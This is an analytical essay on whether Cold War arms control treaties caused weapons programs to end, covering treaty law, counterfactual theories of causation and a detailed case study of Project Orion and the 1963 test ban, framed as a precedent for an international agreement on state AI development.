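# Arms control treaties as the cause of ending weapons programs, and whether one could end state AI development

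## How a treaty can end a weapons program, and how to tell whether it did

People discussing arms control often make two claims about the Cold War. The first is that the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 ended Project Orion, an American plan for a spacecraft propelled by a series of nuclear explosions. The treaty banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The second is that the ABM Treaty of 1972, which limited American and Soviet defenses against ballistic missiles, ended the American missile defense system Safeguard. The United States shut Safeguard down in 1976, months after it became fully operational.

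The dates are consistent with both claims, but whether the claims are right about cause is harder to settle. The answer bears on whether an international agreement could end state AI development, meaning the building of the most capable AI systems by governments or by companies they fund or direct. Arms control is the obvious precedent if treaties did end weapons programs.

A weapons program is a funded government effort to design, build or operate a weapon or military system, at any stage from study to deployment. A program is terminated when its funding, construction or operation ends. A delay, a smaller budget or a new name for the same work does not count as termination.

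### What a treaty is and when it binds

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, whatever its title, so a "protocol" or a "convention" can be a treaty. An arms control treaty limits weapons or military activities: which kinds of weapons a state may have, how many, where, or what it may do to develop them.

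A treaty usually becomes binding in steps. Negotiators agree on a text and representatives sign it, but signing alone often commits a state to little. If the treaty requires ratification, the state consents to be bound by ratifying it, after getting any approval its constitution requires (in the United States, the advice and consent of the Senate). The treaty then enters into force on the date or after the event its text specifies. The Partial Test Ban Treaty required ratification by the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union. The three signed it on 5 August 1963, and it entered into force on 10 October, according to *Treaty banning nuclear weapon tests in the atmosphere*, a page in CVCE's online archive of European history. The ABM Treaty was signed on 26 May 1972 and entered into force on 3 October.

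A treaty can begin to constrain a weapons program after it is signed but before it becomes law. Under Article 18 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a state that has signed a treaty must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it will not join. The convention came into force only in 1980 and does not apply to earlier treaties, but the United States and the Soviet Union had their own understanding in 1972. In the letter that submitted the ABM Treaty to President Nixon, the Department of State (1972) reported that neither side would do anything the treaty prohibited while ratification was pending, unless one of them gave notice that it was backing out.

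A treaty can also stop binding a party that withdraws. A withdrawal clause lets a party leave lawfully after giving notice. The 1963 test ban, formally the *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere*, requires three months' notice from a party that decides "extraordinary events" have jeopardized its supreme interests. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), or ABM Treaty, required six months' notice and a statement of what the events were. Under both, the departing party judges its own reasons. President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal from the ABM Treaty on 13 December 2001, and the United States was out on 13 June 2002, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*. The default rule for treaties without a withdrawal clause is stricter. A party may leave only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the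 treaty implies it, and it must give at least twelve months' notice.

So neither treaty could make a program impossible, but each attached consequences to continuing one. A government that wanted Orion badly enough could have left the test ban in three months, though the consequences might well have included renewed Soviet tests in the atmosphere. When a treaty with a withdrawal clause ends a program, it does so because the government prefers keeping the treaty to continuing the program.

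That preference depends in part on whether the other side is keeping its word. Treaties have varied widely in how they let parties check this. The test ban has no article on verification; the three governments could not agree on a system for it, according to the Nuclear Museum, an American museum of atomic history. The ABM Treaty relied on "national technical means", each side's own satellites and other sensors, and barred both sides from interfering with them or deliberately concealing things from them. The INF Treaty of 1987, which abolished American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometers, added data exchanges and short-notice inspections, up to 20 a year according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group.

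Wolfsthal, a former White House arms control official, writes in *Why Arms Control?* (2020) that good agreements build in the assumption that the partner will not comply. Monitoring is then meant to give early warning of evasion, according to *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2023), the Congressional Research Service's catalog of treaties for Congress. Monitoring also helps historians judge whether a program ended, because without it, a program that looks finished may only have been hidden.

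### What a treaty can forbid, and at what stage

Some treaty rules ban an activity without naming any program. How much such a rule damages a program depends on whether the program can get what it needs another way. The *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere* covers "any nuclear weapon test explosion, or any other nuclear explosion". The second half of that phrase has no exemption for propulsion, so it applies to a spacecraft driven by nuclear explosions, and that work could not be moved underground. Bomb designers could move their tests there, because the treaty allowed underground explosions as long as no radioactive debris crossed the border. The State Department, as quoted by the Nuclear Museum, concluded that the ban had little practical effect on the development of nuclear weapons.

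A cap allows a weapon but limits its number, location or performance. Article III of the ABM Treaty, for example, let each side defend two areas, its capital and one field of missile silos, with no more than 100 launchers and 100 interceptors in each. A 1974 protocol cut the two areas to one. Because a capped program is still legal, a cap can end it only indirectly, by making what remains too small to be worth the money. Someone, usually a legislature or a ministry, still has to decide to stop the program, which makes it harder to prove that the treaty caused it to end.

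The most direct rule requires the parties to destroy or dismantle certain weapons by a set date. The INF Treaty (text at Reagan Library, 1987) lists the missiles by type, including the American Pershing II and the Soviet SS-20, and gave the two countries three years from entry into force to eliminate all their intermediate-range missiles. It also banned them from producing or flight-testing any more.

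Treaties combine these rules. Besides its cap, the ABM Treaty banned the development, testing and deployment of defenses based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. Article VIII required both sides to destroy or dismantle anything beyond the permitted numbers or outside the permitted areas. Any claim about the treaty's effect on a program therefore needs to specify which article had that effect.

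The same goes for the stage a program has reached. A program starts with study (calculations, drawings and small experiments), then moves through development (prototypes and tests), construction and operation. The ABM Treaty's definition of a component covered hardware that was operational, under construction, in testing, under repair or mothballed, but not work on paper.

Weapons programs are generally harder to end at later stages, though this claim rests more on ordinary politics than on any measured law. A study employs few people, and few are disappointed when it stops. By the time of construction, there are contracts, jobs, a site in some legislator's district and money already spent that officials would have to write off. Once a system is operating, military plans come to depend on it, and shutting it down means dismantling something the public has paid for. This is only a tendency,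 because an operating system also needs yearly funding, which a legislature can refuse.

The programs that are easiest for a government to give up are often the ones whose end a rival finds hardest to confirm, because satellites can detect a radar building the size of a city block but not a study.

Studies and early development projects often end without any treaty. If a young program ends soon after a treaty, it may already have had poor prospects, so the treaty may not deserve credit for ending it.

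### What it means to say the treaty did it

The philosopher David Lewis described a cause as something that makes a difference compared with what would have happened without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) details the theory he published in 1973, in which one event depends causally on an earlier one if the later event would not have occurred without the earlier one. Courts in the English-speaking world use nearly the same rule, called the but-for test. They ask whether the victim would have come to the same harm but for the defendant's act, in the wording of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*.

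Under the counterfactual test, a treaty helped cause a weapons program to end if the program would have continued without the treaty, all else being the same.

Lewis's rule for keeping "all else the same" is to hold the past fixed until just before the event in question, change only that event, and consider what would have followed. For the ABM Treaty, this means keeping everything as it was on the morning of 26 May 1972, including the budget, the state of radar technology, and the warmer relations between Washington and Moscow, and supposing only that the signing fell through. Later events may then differ. The Soviet Union might have built more defenses, and Congress might have funded more American ones in response. But the rule doesn't allow us to remove the political mood that produced the treaty along with the treaty itself.

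A claim that a treaty ended a program must also specify a period. Suppose a struggling program has a 25 percent risk of cancellation every year. Its chance of surviving five years is 0.75 to the fifth power, or about 24 percent. A treaty that ends the program in the first year raises the risk of cancellation for that year from 25 percent to 100, but raises the risk over five years only from 76 percent to 100. Lewis allowed for cases like this by counting an effect as dependent on a cause if the effect would have been much less likely without it. The length of the period and what counts as "much less likely" are both matters of judgment.

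In an example from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, rain in December delays a forest fire from January to February. By common sense, the rain is a cause of the delay but not of the fire. By the same reasoning, a treaty that closes a doomed program a year early is a cause of the early date but not of the program's end.

The but-for test also counts too many things as causes. The Legal Theory Lexicon's *Causation* (2004), an introduction for law students, points out that when a driver runs a red light and hits another car, the other driver's alarm clock is a but-for cause of the crash, because without it she would have been at home in bed. A treaty can likewise pass the test and still be only one of dozens of conditions that a program's end depended on. People who say "the treaty ended the program" normally mean more than this. They mean that the program was continuing and the treaty was what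 stopped it.

The standard problem for the but-for test is overdetermination, in which each of two causes would have been enough on its own. Suppose two bullets from a firing squad strike a prisoner at the same instant, one through the heart and one through the brain. Either would have killed him, so he would have died even if one marksman had missed. By the but-for test, absurdly, neither marksman caused his death. The equivalent for a weapons program would be a treaty that bans its tests in the same week that the legislature eliminates its entire budget.

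When several acts were each enough to cause an outcome, courts treat each one as a cause, which makes sense when the purpose is to hold people responsible. Someone deciding whether to rely on treaties needs to know whether the treaty would have ended the program by itself. In an overdetermined case it would have, which is encouraging. But nobody observed the treaty working alone, so the claim that it would have been enough is another counterfactual that needs its own evidence.

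A weapons program seldom faces two pressures that would each have ended it alone. More often it faces several, none of which would have been enough by itself. When any two of three factors would have been enough to produce an outcome, the law generally counts each of the three as a cause. By the same reasoning, a treaty that combined in this way with a technical failure and a budget squeeze was a cause of the program's end, though not the only one.

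Pre-emption looks similar but has a different answer. Two assassins agree that one of them will shoot a dictator. The first fires, and the second holds his fire when he sees her pull the trigger. The dictator would have died that day even without the first assassin, but her bullet killed him. Lewis's solution was to follow the chain of events. The second assassin has stood down by the time the bullet is in the air, so the death depends on the bullet, and the bullet depends on the woman who fired it.

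A treaty can end a weapons program that would soon have ended anyway. For example, a finance ministry may have already drafted an order to cancel a program when a treaty takes effect and the program closes under its terms. The treaty ended the program, although without it the program would have been cancelled within a few months. If the ministry instead cancels the program in the spring and the treaty bans the work in the autumn, the treaty did not end the program.

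The definition therefore has to cover two senses of "cause." A treaty is a cause in the full sense if the program would have continued without it over the period in question. It is a cause in a weaker sense if it ended the program but something else would have ended it anyway. Showing that a treaty was a cause in the weaker sense may settle what deserves the credit, but it gives little reason to expect that a similar treaty would stop a program its government was determined to keep.

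Reverse causation is easier to miss than either. A government may find that a weapons system doesn't work or costs too much, and so become willing to bargain it away. Observers can then credit the treaty with ending a program that the government already had reason to drop. They would be making the same mistake as a passer-by who sees a car disappear from the street a week after its owner and his neighbor agreed to keep their cars off it, and concludes that the agreement worked. The owner signed the agreement and got rid of the car because his engine had failed and he couldn't afford another.

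Evidence suggests this was common. The Congressional Research Service judged that Cold War agreements "rarely forced either side to accept significant changes in its planned nuclear forces". It also describes how, after the Cold War, George W. Bush planned to cut American nuclear forces without a treaty and put the cuts into one only after Russia insisted.

The weakness here is a common cause of the treaty and the program's end. Lewis's rule handles this case in principle, because with the same weakness and no treaty, the program would still have ended. In practice, an observer who sees only the treaty and the program's end can't tell that something else caused both.

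Even then, the treaty may have helped keep the program from restarting. A government that gives up a failing system may want it back when the technology improves, and a treaty can make that harder. Wolfsthal attributes the closing of the Safeguard missile defense system to immature technology, but thinks the ABM Treaty probably saved the United States from spending billions on further attempts.

### Four kinds of evidence

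We can't observe what would have happened after 1963 without the test ban, so we have to infer it from the surviving evidence. The easiest evidence to check is a treaty's text. The Department of State told Nixon that the ABM Treaty would not prohibit the Safeguard missile defense site under construction near Grand Forks, North Dakota, but would preclude completing or keeping the one near Malmstrom, Montana. The text supports a direct causal claim about the Montana site, because Article VIII required the United States to dismantle what it had begun building there. It rules out a direct claim about the North Dakota site, so anyone who credits the treaty with closing that site has to argue that the treaty's cap made it not worth keeping.

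A treaty's text shows which weapons a government agreed to give up. It doesn't show whether the government wanted those weapons, and a ban on something nobody was going to build changes nothing. The text also doesn't show whether the government complied.

If a program lost its funding before negotiations began, the treaty did not cause the cut. But officials act on treaties they see coming, and a budget office that expects a ban next year may stop funding the program this year. The end of the program should therefore sometimes be compared with the start of serious talks rather than the treaty's entry into force. When a program ends after the treaty, the sequence alone proves very little, and a long gap weakens the case further because it leaves more time for other causes. Safeguard, for example, shut down four years after the ABM Treaty was signed.

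What decision-makers wrote at the time bears most directly on why a program ended. A budget memorandum or committee report may give the reason funding stopped, and a draft cancellation that predates the treaty would be direct evidence that the program was going to be cancelled anyway. But officials write for a purpose. A department that wants the Senate's consent to a treaty has a motive to play down the loss of the banned system. Engineers whose project was cancelled have a motive to blame the treaty, because that is more comfortable than admitting the project was judged too expensive or unworkable. A minister can also cite a treaty as a dignified reason for a cut made on other grounds. Papers written before a decision, by people choosing between real alternatives, deserve more weight than memoirs, and admissions against the writer's interest deserve more weight than statements that serve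 it. A reason's absence from the record is weak evidence either way, because officials may not have written down a constraint that everyone took for granted.

One way to judge a treaty's effect is to compare the program with similar ones under different rules. The treaty looks less important if a rival project it did not cover lost its funding in the same years for similar reasons, and more important if that project flourished. Comparing programs under identical rules also helps. The 1974 protocol allowed the United States and the Soviet Union one site and 100 interceptors each. If one country kept its site while the other gave its site up, the allowance alone could not explain the difference.

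Comparison is limited because there are few large weapons programs and no two are much alike. They differ in cost, military use and who defends them in government, and any of these differences can explain why one program ended and another didn't. Comparisons are also better at supporting general claims, such as that test bans tend to hurt programs that need tests, than at establishing what happened in a single case. Government documents from the time, if they were kept, are usually better evidence of why a particular program ended when it did.

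## Project Orion and the ban on nuclear explosions in space

Much of the evidence from Orion's time survives, including engineering reports, the telegrams American negotiators sent home from the treaty talks in Moscow, and an article that one of the project's physicists published six months after it ended. Each of these is more complicated than the popular account, in which the test ban alone ended the project. The National Research Council wrote in *Priorities in Space Science Enabled by Nuclear Power and Propulsion* (2006) that the treaty banned atmospheric tests, "essentially killing the program". The defense analyst Abhijnan Rej also treats the proposed ban as Orion's death-knell in *Freeman Dyson and the Challenges of the First Nuclear Age*, published in The Wire Science.

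### How Orion would have worked

An Orion spacecraft would have carried many small nuclear bombs and thrown them out behind it, about one every second. Each explosion would turn inert material packed with the bomb into plasma, a hot, electrically charged gas, and drive much of it against a large round metal plate at the back of the ship, called the "pusher". The plate would jump forward, and shock absorbers between it and the crew would spread the jolt over a longer time. The plate would then be back in position for the next bomb.

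Bernstein (2020), in *Reflections on Project Orion*, recalls that when he joined the project as a young physicist in 1958, he thought it completely mad because the bombs would melt anything near them. The plate would survive because the plasma from each bomb would touch it only briefly. Day and Nance (1965), in *Nuclear Pulse Propulsion (Orion) Technical Status Summary and Ground-Oriented Development Plan*, gave the project's final figures. The plasma would press on the plate at about 120,000 kelvin for only a few hundred microseconds, damaging a surface layer a few thousandths of an inch thick. The rest of the engine would stay below about 600 degrees Fahrenheit (315 Celsius). The shock absorbers would cut the acceleration from about 10,000 times gravity to a few times gravity, which a crew could withstand.

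The designers accepted bombs because of exhaust velocity, the speed at which a rocket throws material out behind it. The faster the exhaust, the less material the rocket has to carry. The physicist Freeman Dyson, who had worked on Orion since 1958, wrote in *Death of a Project* (1965) that the starting mass roughly triples each time a mission's total change of velocity grows by one exhaust velocity. Chemical rockets reach exhaust velocities of at most about 4 kilometers per second, and rockets that heat their propellant in a nuclear reactor about 8, because a hotter exhaust would destroy the engine.

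If a mission needs a total velocity change of 16 kilometers per second and the exhaust velocity is 4 kilometers per second, the change is four times the exhaust velocity. Dyson's approximation multiplies the starting mass by 3 for each multiple of the exhaust velocity, so the rocket must weigh 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 tons at the start for every ton that finishes the trip. With an exhaust velocity of 20 kilometers per second, the change is only 0.8 times the exhaust velocity, and the starting mass falls to 3^0.8, or about 2.4 tons. The exact formula is starting mass ÷ final mass = e^(Δv/V), where Δv is the velocity change, V is the exhaust velocity, and e is about 2.718, which Dyson rounds to 3.

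| Exhaust velocity | Type of engine | Starting mass per ton at the end, Dyson's rule | Exact formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 km/s | Chemical rocket | 81 tons | 55 tons |
| 8 km/s | Reactor-heated rocket | 9 tons | 7.4 tons |
| 20 km/s | Orion | 2.4 tons | 2.2 tons |

The 20 in the last row is near the low end of the project's estimates. *Orion Space Propulsion* (Nance, Burke and Woodcock, 1965) gave a range of about 18 to 32 kilometers per second for an engine 10 meters across. Electric engines, which push out a jet of charged particles, also avoid the temperature limit, but their thrust is so weak that they accelerate slowly. Dyson's case for Orion was that no other engine then known combined a fast exhaust with strong thrust.

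Orion's advantage depended on the trip. Woodcock, who worked at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center and wrote the civilian part of *Orion Space Propulsion*, compared Orion with a reactor-heated rocket for a 450-day round trip to Mars with eight people. In a year when the planets were well placed, Orion needed 367 tons in Earth orbit and the reactor-heated rocket 833. In a bad year the figures were 472 and 2,600. For a much harder expedition, with twenty people and a hundred days' travel each way, Orion needed 3,750 tons. The reactor-heated rocket needed about 8,000, and could manage the trip only by flying slowly and bringing the crew straight down on return. The case for Orion was strongest for expeditions like this, but nobody had approved one. Woodcock did not think the saving on the easy trip was decisive, because engineers were already well along with the reactor-heated rocket while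 Orion was still a concept.

### Seven years of small contracts

The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and his colleague Cornelius Everett worked out the first detailed design for a vehicle propelled by nuclear explosions at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory in 1955. Their 12-ton missile would have accelerated fast enough to kill any passenger. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos bomb designer, proposed ships of 1,000 to 10,000 tons with shock absorbers. He led the work from the spring of 1958 at General Atomic, a division of the General Dynamics Corporation in San Diego.

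NASA did not yet exist, so Taylor went to the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), the Defense Department's new office for speculative research. According to Kantrowitz's *Project Orion* (2002), ARPA paid for a $1 million feasibility study. The contract let the team name peaceful exploration of the planets as the main goal. Early on, the team flew a 300-pound model to about 200 feet on five charges of TNT, to show that a craft pushed by explosions behind it would stay upright.

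ARPA decided to drop Orion in 1960. NASA, which by then ran civilian spaceflight, refused to take it over because it would be "extremely difficult to divert funds from nearer-term projects," according to a reply that Kantrowitz quotes. The Air Force took Orion on, but by law it could run only military projects, so Orion became a weapons program in name, although its engineers wanted to go to Mars and Saturn.

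Some of the military uses were proposed in earnest, not just to satisfy paperwork requirements. John Burke, the Air Force officer among Nance and colleagues, described a fleet of about 20 crewed ships that would carry nuclear weapons and wait so far out in space that a Soviet attack would take a day or more to reach them. He added that the Defense Department did not necessarily endorse his ideas. According to Dyson, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and Harold Brown, the Pentagon's head of research, thought the military case for Orion was either spurious or undesirable. Each year they turned down the Air Force's requests for more money.

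Kantrowitz describes another setback before the treaty. He sat on a committee that reported favorably on nuclear propulsion in March 1961, and he says Vice President Lyndon Johnson had the report classified Top Secret and locked the copies in his safe. Kantrowitz believed Johnson wanted to protect space projects in the southern states, but this is one man's opinion, and he was still angry about the episode forty years later.

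In 1963 NASA's Marshall Center gave the team a small study contract, which led the engineers to replace their giant ship, designed to take off from the ground on its own bombs, with one small enough for Saturn V rockets to lift in pieces. The new ship would set off its first bomb only in orbit. In 1964 the Air Force, tired of paying for a project that McNamara would not let grow, announced that the project would continue only if NASA made a serious contribution. NASA decided in December not to do so and announced its decision in January 1965.

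Orion had cost about $10 million over seven years, or some $1.4 million a year. Bernstein puts its peak staff at about fifty. The money had gone to theory, design studies, physics experiments and component tests, and nobody had built a vehicle.

### How the treaty came to cover a spacecraft

The test ban prohibits "any other nuclear explosion" regardless of its size or distance from Earth, and makes no exception for propulsion. Woodcock's easy Mars trip called for 191 tons of bombs weighing 100 to 200 kilograms each, or about 1,000 to 2,000 nuclear explosions, each of which would breach the treaty.

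The words "any other nuclear explosion" came from the Western side, which at first included an exception to them. The talks opened in Moscow on 15 July 1963. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would not allow any inspections, so the American and British envoys, Averell Harriman and Lord Hailsham, said they would accept a ban limited to three environments without them, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the meeting. Article 2 of their draft would have permitted an explosion for peaceful purposes wherever the original parties, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, all agreed to it. A second, more complicated way of permitting such explosions was never proposed.

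Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, objected the next day. Harriman reported his reasoning in *Telegram 186 from Moscow, July 17*: the treaty already left underground explosions legal, and another exception would lower its value in the eyes of the public. Hailsham then pointed out that the Soviet draft banned only weapon tests. Read literally, it permitted peaceful explosions anywhere, so Orion could have flown. The Americans and the British wanted to close this gap, and Harriman replied that if the Western side gave up Article 2, Article 1 should say precisely that it covered all nuclear explosions.

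Washington had already authorized Harriman to trade the peaceful-uses clause for a clause allowing withdrawal from the treaty, according to instructions quoted in a footnote to his *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*. If he gave up the peaceful-uses clause, he was to make it understood that Article I "included peaceful uses explosions in prohibited environments". By 17 July the drafting committee had agreed on a ban covering "any other nuclear explosion", but the words "except as provided in Article II" were still in dispute. Harriman and Fisher sent that text to Washington in *Telegram 183 from Moscow, July 18*. The exception was the only disagreement left on the article, according to the State Department's *Telegram 184 from Moscow, July 17*, and Harriman told Gromyko that withdrawal mattered more to the United States than peaceful uses did. He feared that the Senate might reject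 a treaty without a withdrawal clause.

On 19 July Harriman offered "with reluctance" to drop the exception in Article 2 if Gromyko accepted a withdrawal clause acceptable to the Americans. The State Department's *Telegram 223 from Moscow, July 19*, shows them still arguing over the wording of that clause, but nobody tried to keep the exception. Three days later Harriman stated for the record that any party could later propose an amendment to allow peaceful explosions, and Gromyko agreed to consider such a proposal without committing himself. Harriman and Fisher had wanted amendments to be easy for the sake of Plowshare, the American program for using nuclear explosions in engineering. The State Department's *Telegram 271 from Moscow, July 22*, gives as examples a new canal across Panama and Soviet plans to build canals and reverse a river, and none of these telegrams mentions a spacecraft.

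Keeping Article 2 would not have allowed Orion to fly without Soviet consent. The article's exception required that consent, and so did the amendment rule that replaced it, because all three original parties had to favor an amendment.

Acting Secretary of State George Ball explained to the Senate that the phrase "any other nuclear explosion" included peaceful explosions, because without extra controls they would be hard to distinguish from weapon tests, according to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*. Orion illustrated the difficulty because its propellant units were modified nuclear devices with yields of roughly 100 to 700 tons of TNT, and former weapon designers worked on them.

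The Soviet government later read the phrase "any other nuclear explosion" even more broadly. In January 1965, the month Orion ended, American engineers in the nuclear rocket program deliberately ran a Kiwi reactor until it destroyed itself. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, quoted the phrase in a complaint to Llewellyn Thompson of the State Department. Thompson answered that a burned-out reactor was not a nuclear explosion, but Dobrynin left unconvinced. The State Department's *Arms Control and Disarmament* includes Thompson's note of the conversation. Since the Soviet government objected to the destruction of one reactor in the desert, it is very unlikely to have accepted a thousand bombs in orbit.

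The treaty therefore ruled out flight unless the parties amended it or the United States withdrew, but it still allowed research on the ground. Day and Nance planned to develop the engine there, using chemical explosives to imitate the blows on the plate and a few small underground nuclear tests, which the treaty permitted. They thought they could bring a complete engine to its preliminary flight rating this way, and that only the last phase of development would require nuclear explosions in the air or in space. The plan may be optimistic, because they wrote it in May 1965, after the project had ended, and had every reason to make it look compatible with the law. But the team had repeatedly tested plates and shock absorbers with explosives during 1964.

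The 1963 ban immediately ended the researchers' chances to check their computer code against new nuclear explosions in space. In 1962, an American high-altitude explosion over the Pacific, Starfish, had behaved unexpectedly, but the project's code turned out to describe it well. That gave the team more confidence in the code than any laboratory experiment could.

### Dyson's four groups

In his article, Dyson examined why Project Orion ended and held four groups responsible. He thought all four had acted from good motives that had little to do with Orion itself.

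The chiefs of the Defense Department had spent years stopping the Air Force from building technically interesting machines of doubtful military use. When the Air Force requested Orion on military grounds, they took it for another such machine. Dyson thought they were right, given how the Air Force had to present it.

NASA's leaders at first ignored Orion because it was a secret military project and Congress had told them to stay out of military work. By 1964 that obstacle was gone, but they now wanted to keep the space program popular and, above all, to avoid a spectacular public failure. Dyson wrote that any official who thought about Orion would picture a shipload of atomic bombs going off together and wiping out half of Florida. Engineers could make such an accident impossible, but people would still fear it.

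The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the State Department, much of Congress, the White House staff and the President's Science Advisory Committee promoted the test ban. Most of the people involved had never heard of Orion. Those who had, including some influential members of the science committee, knew it as an Air Force plan for large-scale military operations in space, and they were trying to keep the arms race from spreading to new places.

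Scientists did nothing to save Project Orion. Most regarded propulsion as a job for engineers and thought NASA already spent too much on rockets and too little on instruments. An astronomer who had just failed to get half a million dollars from NASA for a telescope was not going to campaign for an engine costing a few billion.

Of the four groups, only the Defense Department and NASA could grant or withhold funding. Dyson gives the treaty one sentence in his history of the project, writing that after it nuclear explosions were "more than ever politically questionable". The phrase "more than ever" implies that the explosions had been a political problem all along. He closes with the complaint that Orion was the first major expansion of technology in modern times to be "suppressed for political reasons", by which he meant the politics of all four groups and not just the treaty.

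Dyson also had a personal stake, which the article leaves out. He spent the summers of 1962 and 1963 at the Disarmament Agency, the first body on his own list of the treaty's promoters. In an interview recorded in 1998 and published as Web of Stories' *The nuclear test ban and the end of Project Orion*, he described plotting the number of nuclear tests per year since 1945. The number was doubling about every three years. He thought this was because a test took about three years to prepare and raised two new questions, which required two more tests. He concluded that this could not go on and that only a ban would stop it. He chose the ban, though it "meant saying goodbye to Orion."

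He told Retro Report, an American documentary producer, that he then testified in the Senate for a treaty "which meant death to Orion". *Senate Approves Test Ban* (1963), a newsletter from the Federation of American Scientists, confirms that the federation sent him as one of its two witnesses and reports that they discussed missile defense and relations with the Soviet Union. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

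These interviews are somewhat credible because Dyson was admitting to a part in ending a project he loved. They establish that at least one person who understood the ship and the treaty saw in 1963 that he could not have both. They are much weaker evidence about why other people decided in December 1964 not to fund the project. Dyson was speaking decades later and had trouble with the dates, and his 1965 article, written within months of the decision, gave the treaty a smaller role.

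By then Dyson had doubts about Orion unrelated to any treaty. Kantrowitz and Bernstein both report that he calculated in 1959 that fallout from each mission would cause about one extra cancer death worldwide. Lifting the ship on chemical rockets before starting the bombs would not fully solve this, because the Earth's magnetic field could guide charged debris back down. Dyson said in the 1998 interview that the risk was small compared with coal mining or traffic, but that he had become convinced the public would not accept it. In explaining why the project ended, Bernstein mentions the fallout and the lack of a willing funder, but not the treaty.

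The test ban treaty's effect on Orion is hard to judge because alarm about fallout led to both the treaty and the resistance to Orion. Without the treaty, that alarm would still have existed in 1964, and NASA's leaders would still have had to defend launching hundreds of tons of bombs from Florida.

### Programs no treaty forbade

If the test ban was what ended Orion, similar programs outside its reach should have done better. Several did not.

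Project Orion's closest counterparts were the other nuclear engines of the period. The Air Force had tried to build an airplane powered by a reactor. President Kennedy cancelled it in 1961, two years before the test ban, which would not have applied to it because reactors do not explode in normal use. Dyson wrote that the Defense Department stopped the project only after wasting large sums. He added that McNamara had since halted two more Air Force projects, the B-70 bomber and the Dynasoar orbital plane, before they became expensive. Those two projects did not involve nuclear explosions either.

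Project Pluto is a sharper comparison because of its timing. Pluto was a ramjet, an engine that takes in air at high speed and heats it, in this case with a nuclear reactor. It was meant to power a low-flying missile. In May 1964 its engineers ran a fully successful ground test. On 11 June the House Appropriations Committee praised the result but cut the program to $1 million, enough to put it in storage. The committee's report, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pluto*, said there was no "military system or requirement" for the engine. According to the article, Pluto had met every technical and budgetary goal in ten years and was "not a victim of failure". The program ended that summer. Orion met the same objection six months later. It worked on paper, but no agency could name a mission that required it.

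NERVA, the reactor-heated rocket in Woodcock's comparison, is less clear evidence. It was legal under the treaty and lasted until 1972. The National Research Council attributes its end to the lack of a mission. NASA had considered it for an upper stage, a lunar ferry and a trip to Mars, but none of those plans won approval after the Apollo moon landings. NERVA had reached advanced ground tests and had strong support in Congress, yet it did not survive the loss of interest in Mars. Orion would probably have ended the same way by the early 1970s if NASA had taken it on in 1965. Anyone who blames the treaty can fairly point out that NERVA got seven years that Orion did not. But NASA had preferred the reactor rocket since 1960, before there was a treaty to influence it.

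Plowshare, by contrast, lasted until 1977, even though it consisted entirely of nuclear explosions and the treaty covered peaceful explosions without naming them. President Kennedy's (1963) *Special Message to the Senate on the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* promised that research on peaceful uses could continue underground, and it did. Digging a canal was harder because explosions that throw out earth tend to release radioactive debris, which could not lawfully cross a border. In April 1965 the Soviet embassy delivered a note about a recent Plowshare experiment, but the program continued.

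Plowshare does not show that the treaty was harmless to Orion, because a spaceship could not move underground as much of Plowshare's work could. The comparison does show that a committed sponsor made a difference. The Atomic Energy Commission wanted Plowshare, and American diplomats in Moscow bargained over voting rules on Plowshare's behalf. There is no record of anyone in those talks asking for anything for Orion.

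### Would anyone have paid without the treaty?

There is still a good argument that the treaty ended Orion, even though ground research remained legal and the officials who refused the money gave other reasons. A sponsor pays for a spaceship engine because it expects the engine to fly one day, and the treaty removed that prospect. The officials may not have mentioned the ban because everyone knew about it. The timing also fits. In 1964 the Air Force was asking NASA to move beyond a small study toward real development. A ban on flight should matter at that point, because a sponsor has little reason to spend billions on an engine it can't legally use.

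The treaty also ruled out solving the fallout problem by setting off the bombs far from Earth, because it banned nuclear explosions there as well as in the atmosphere. Woodcock calculated that a ship could use a reactor-heated rocket to get 100,000 kilometers from Earth before setting off its first bomb, but this would require about 60 percent more mass in orbit. At that distance, the explosion would presumably not affect the Earth's radiation belts, and much less of its debris would come back.

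The reply establishes that the treaty lowered Orion's chances, but not that they were good beforehand. ARPA gave up the project in 1960, and NASA turned it down at about the same time for lack of money. McNamara and Brown refused to let it expand when nuclear tests in space were still legal. NASA refused again in December 1964, as it had before the treaty, and by then Apollo was taking up far more of its budget and attention.

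Events in 1963 and 1964 also suggest that the treaty did not make the project pointless overnight. NASA first gave the Orion team a contract in the same year as the ban, and the Air Force kept funding the project for about 17 months after the signing. In October 1964 the team persuaded the government to declassify the basic technical facts, which suggests that its director, J. C. Nance, still thought the team could win the argument for the project. Woodcock's March 1965 list of Orion's operational problems included fallout, neutrons, artificial radiation belts, launching plutonium from Florida, danger to nearby spacecraft and crew protection, but not the treaty. This omission is weak evidence, because an engineer may have considered legal questions outside his job.

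The friendlier mood at NASA after 1963 could still support the stronger claim. People in its Office of Manned Space Flight were starting to worry about what they would do after Apollo, and Orion appealed to them. Without the ban, they might have persuaded the agency's leaders to support it. A record of the December 1964 discussion that cited the treaty as the obstacle would be good evidence for this, but Dyson instead attributes the decision to fear of a public disaster. If, for illustration, NASA had a 20 percent chance of approving Orion without the treaty and a 5 percent chance with it, then the treaty raised the chance of Orion's ending from 80 to 95 percent, which is a real effect on a project already likely to end.

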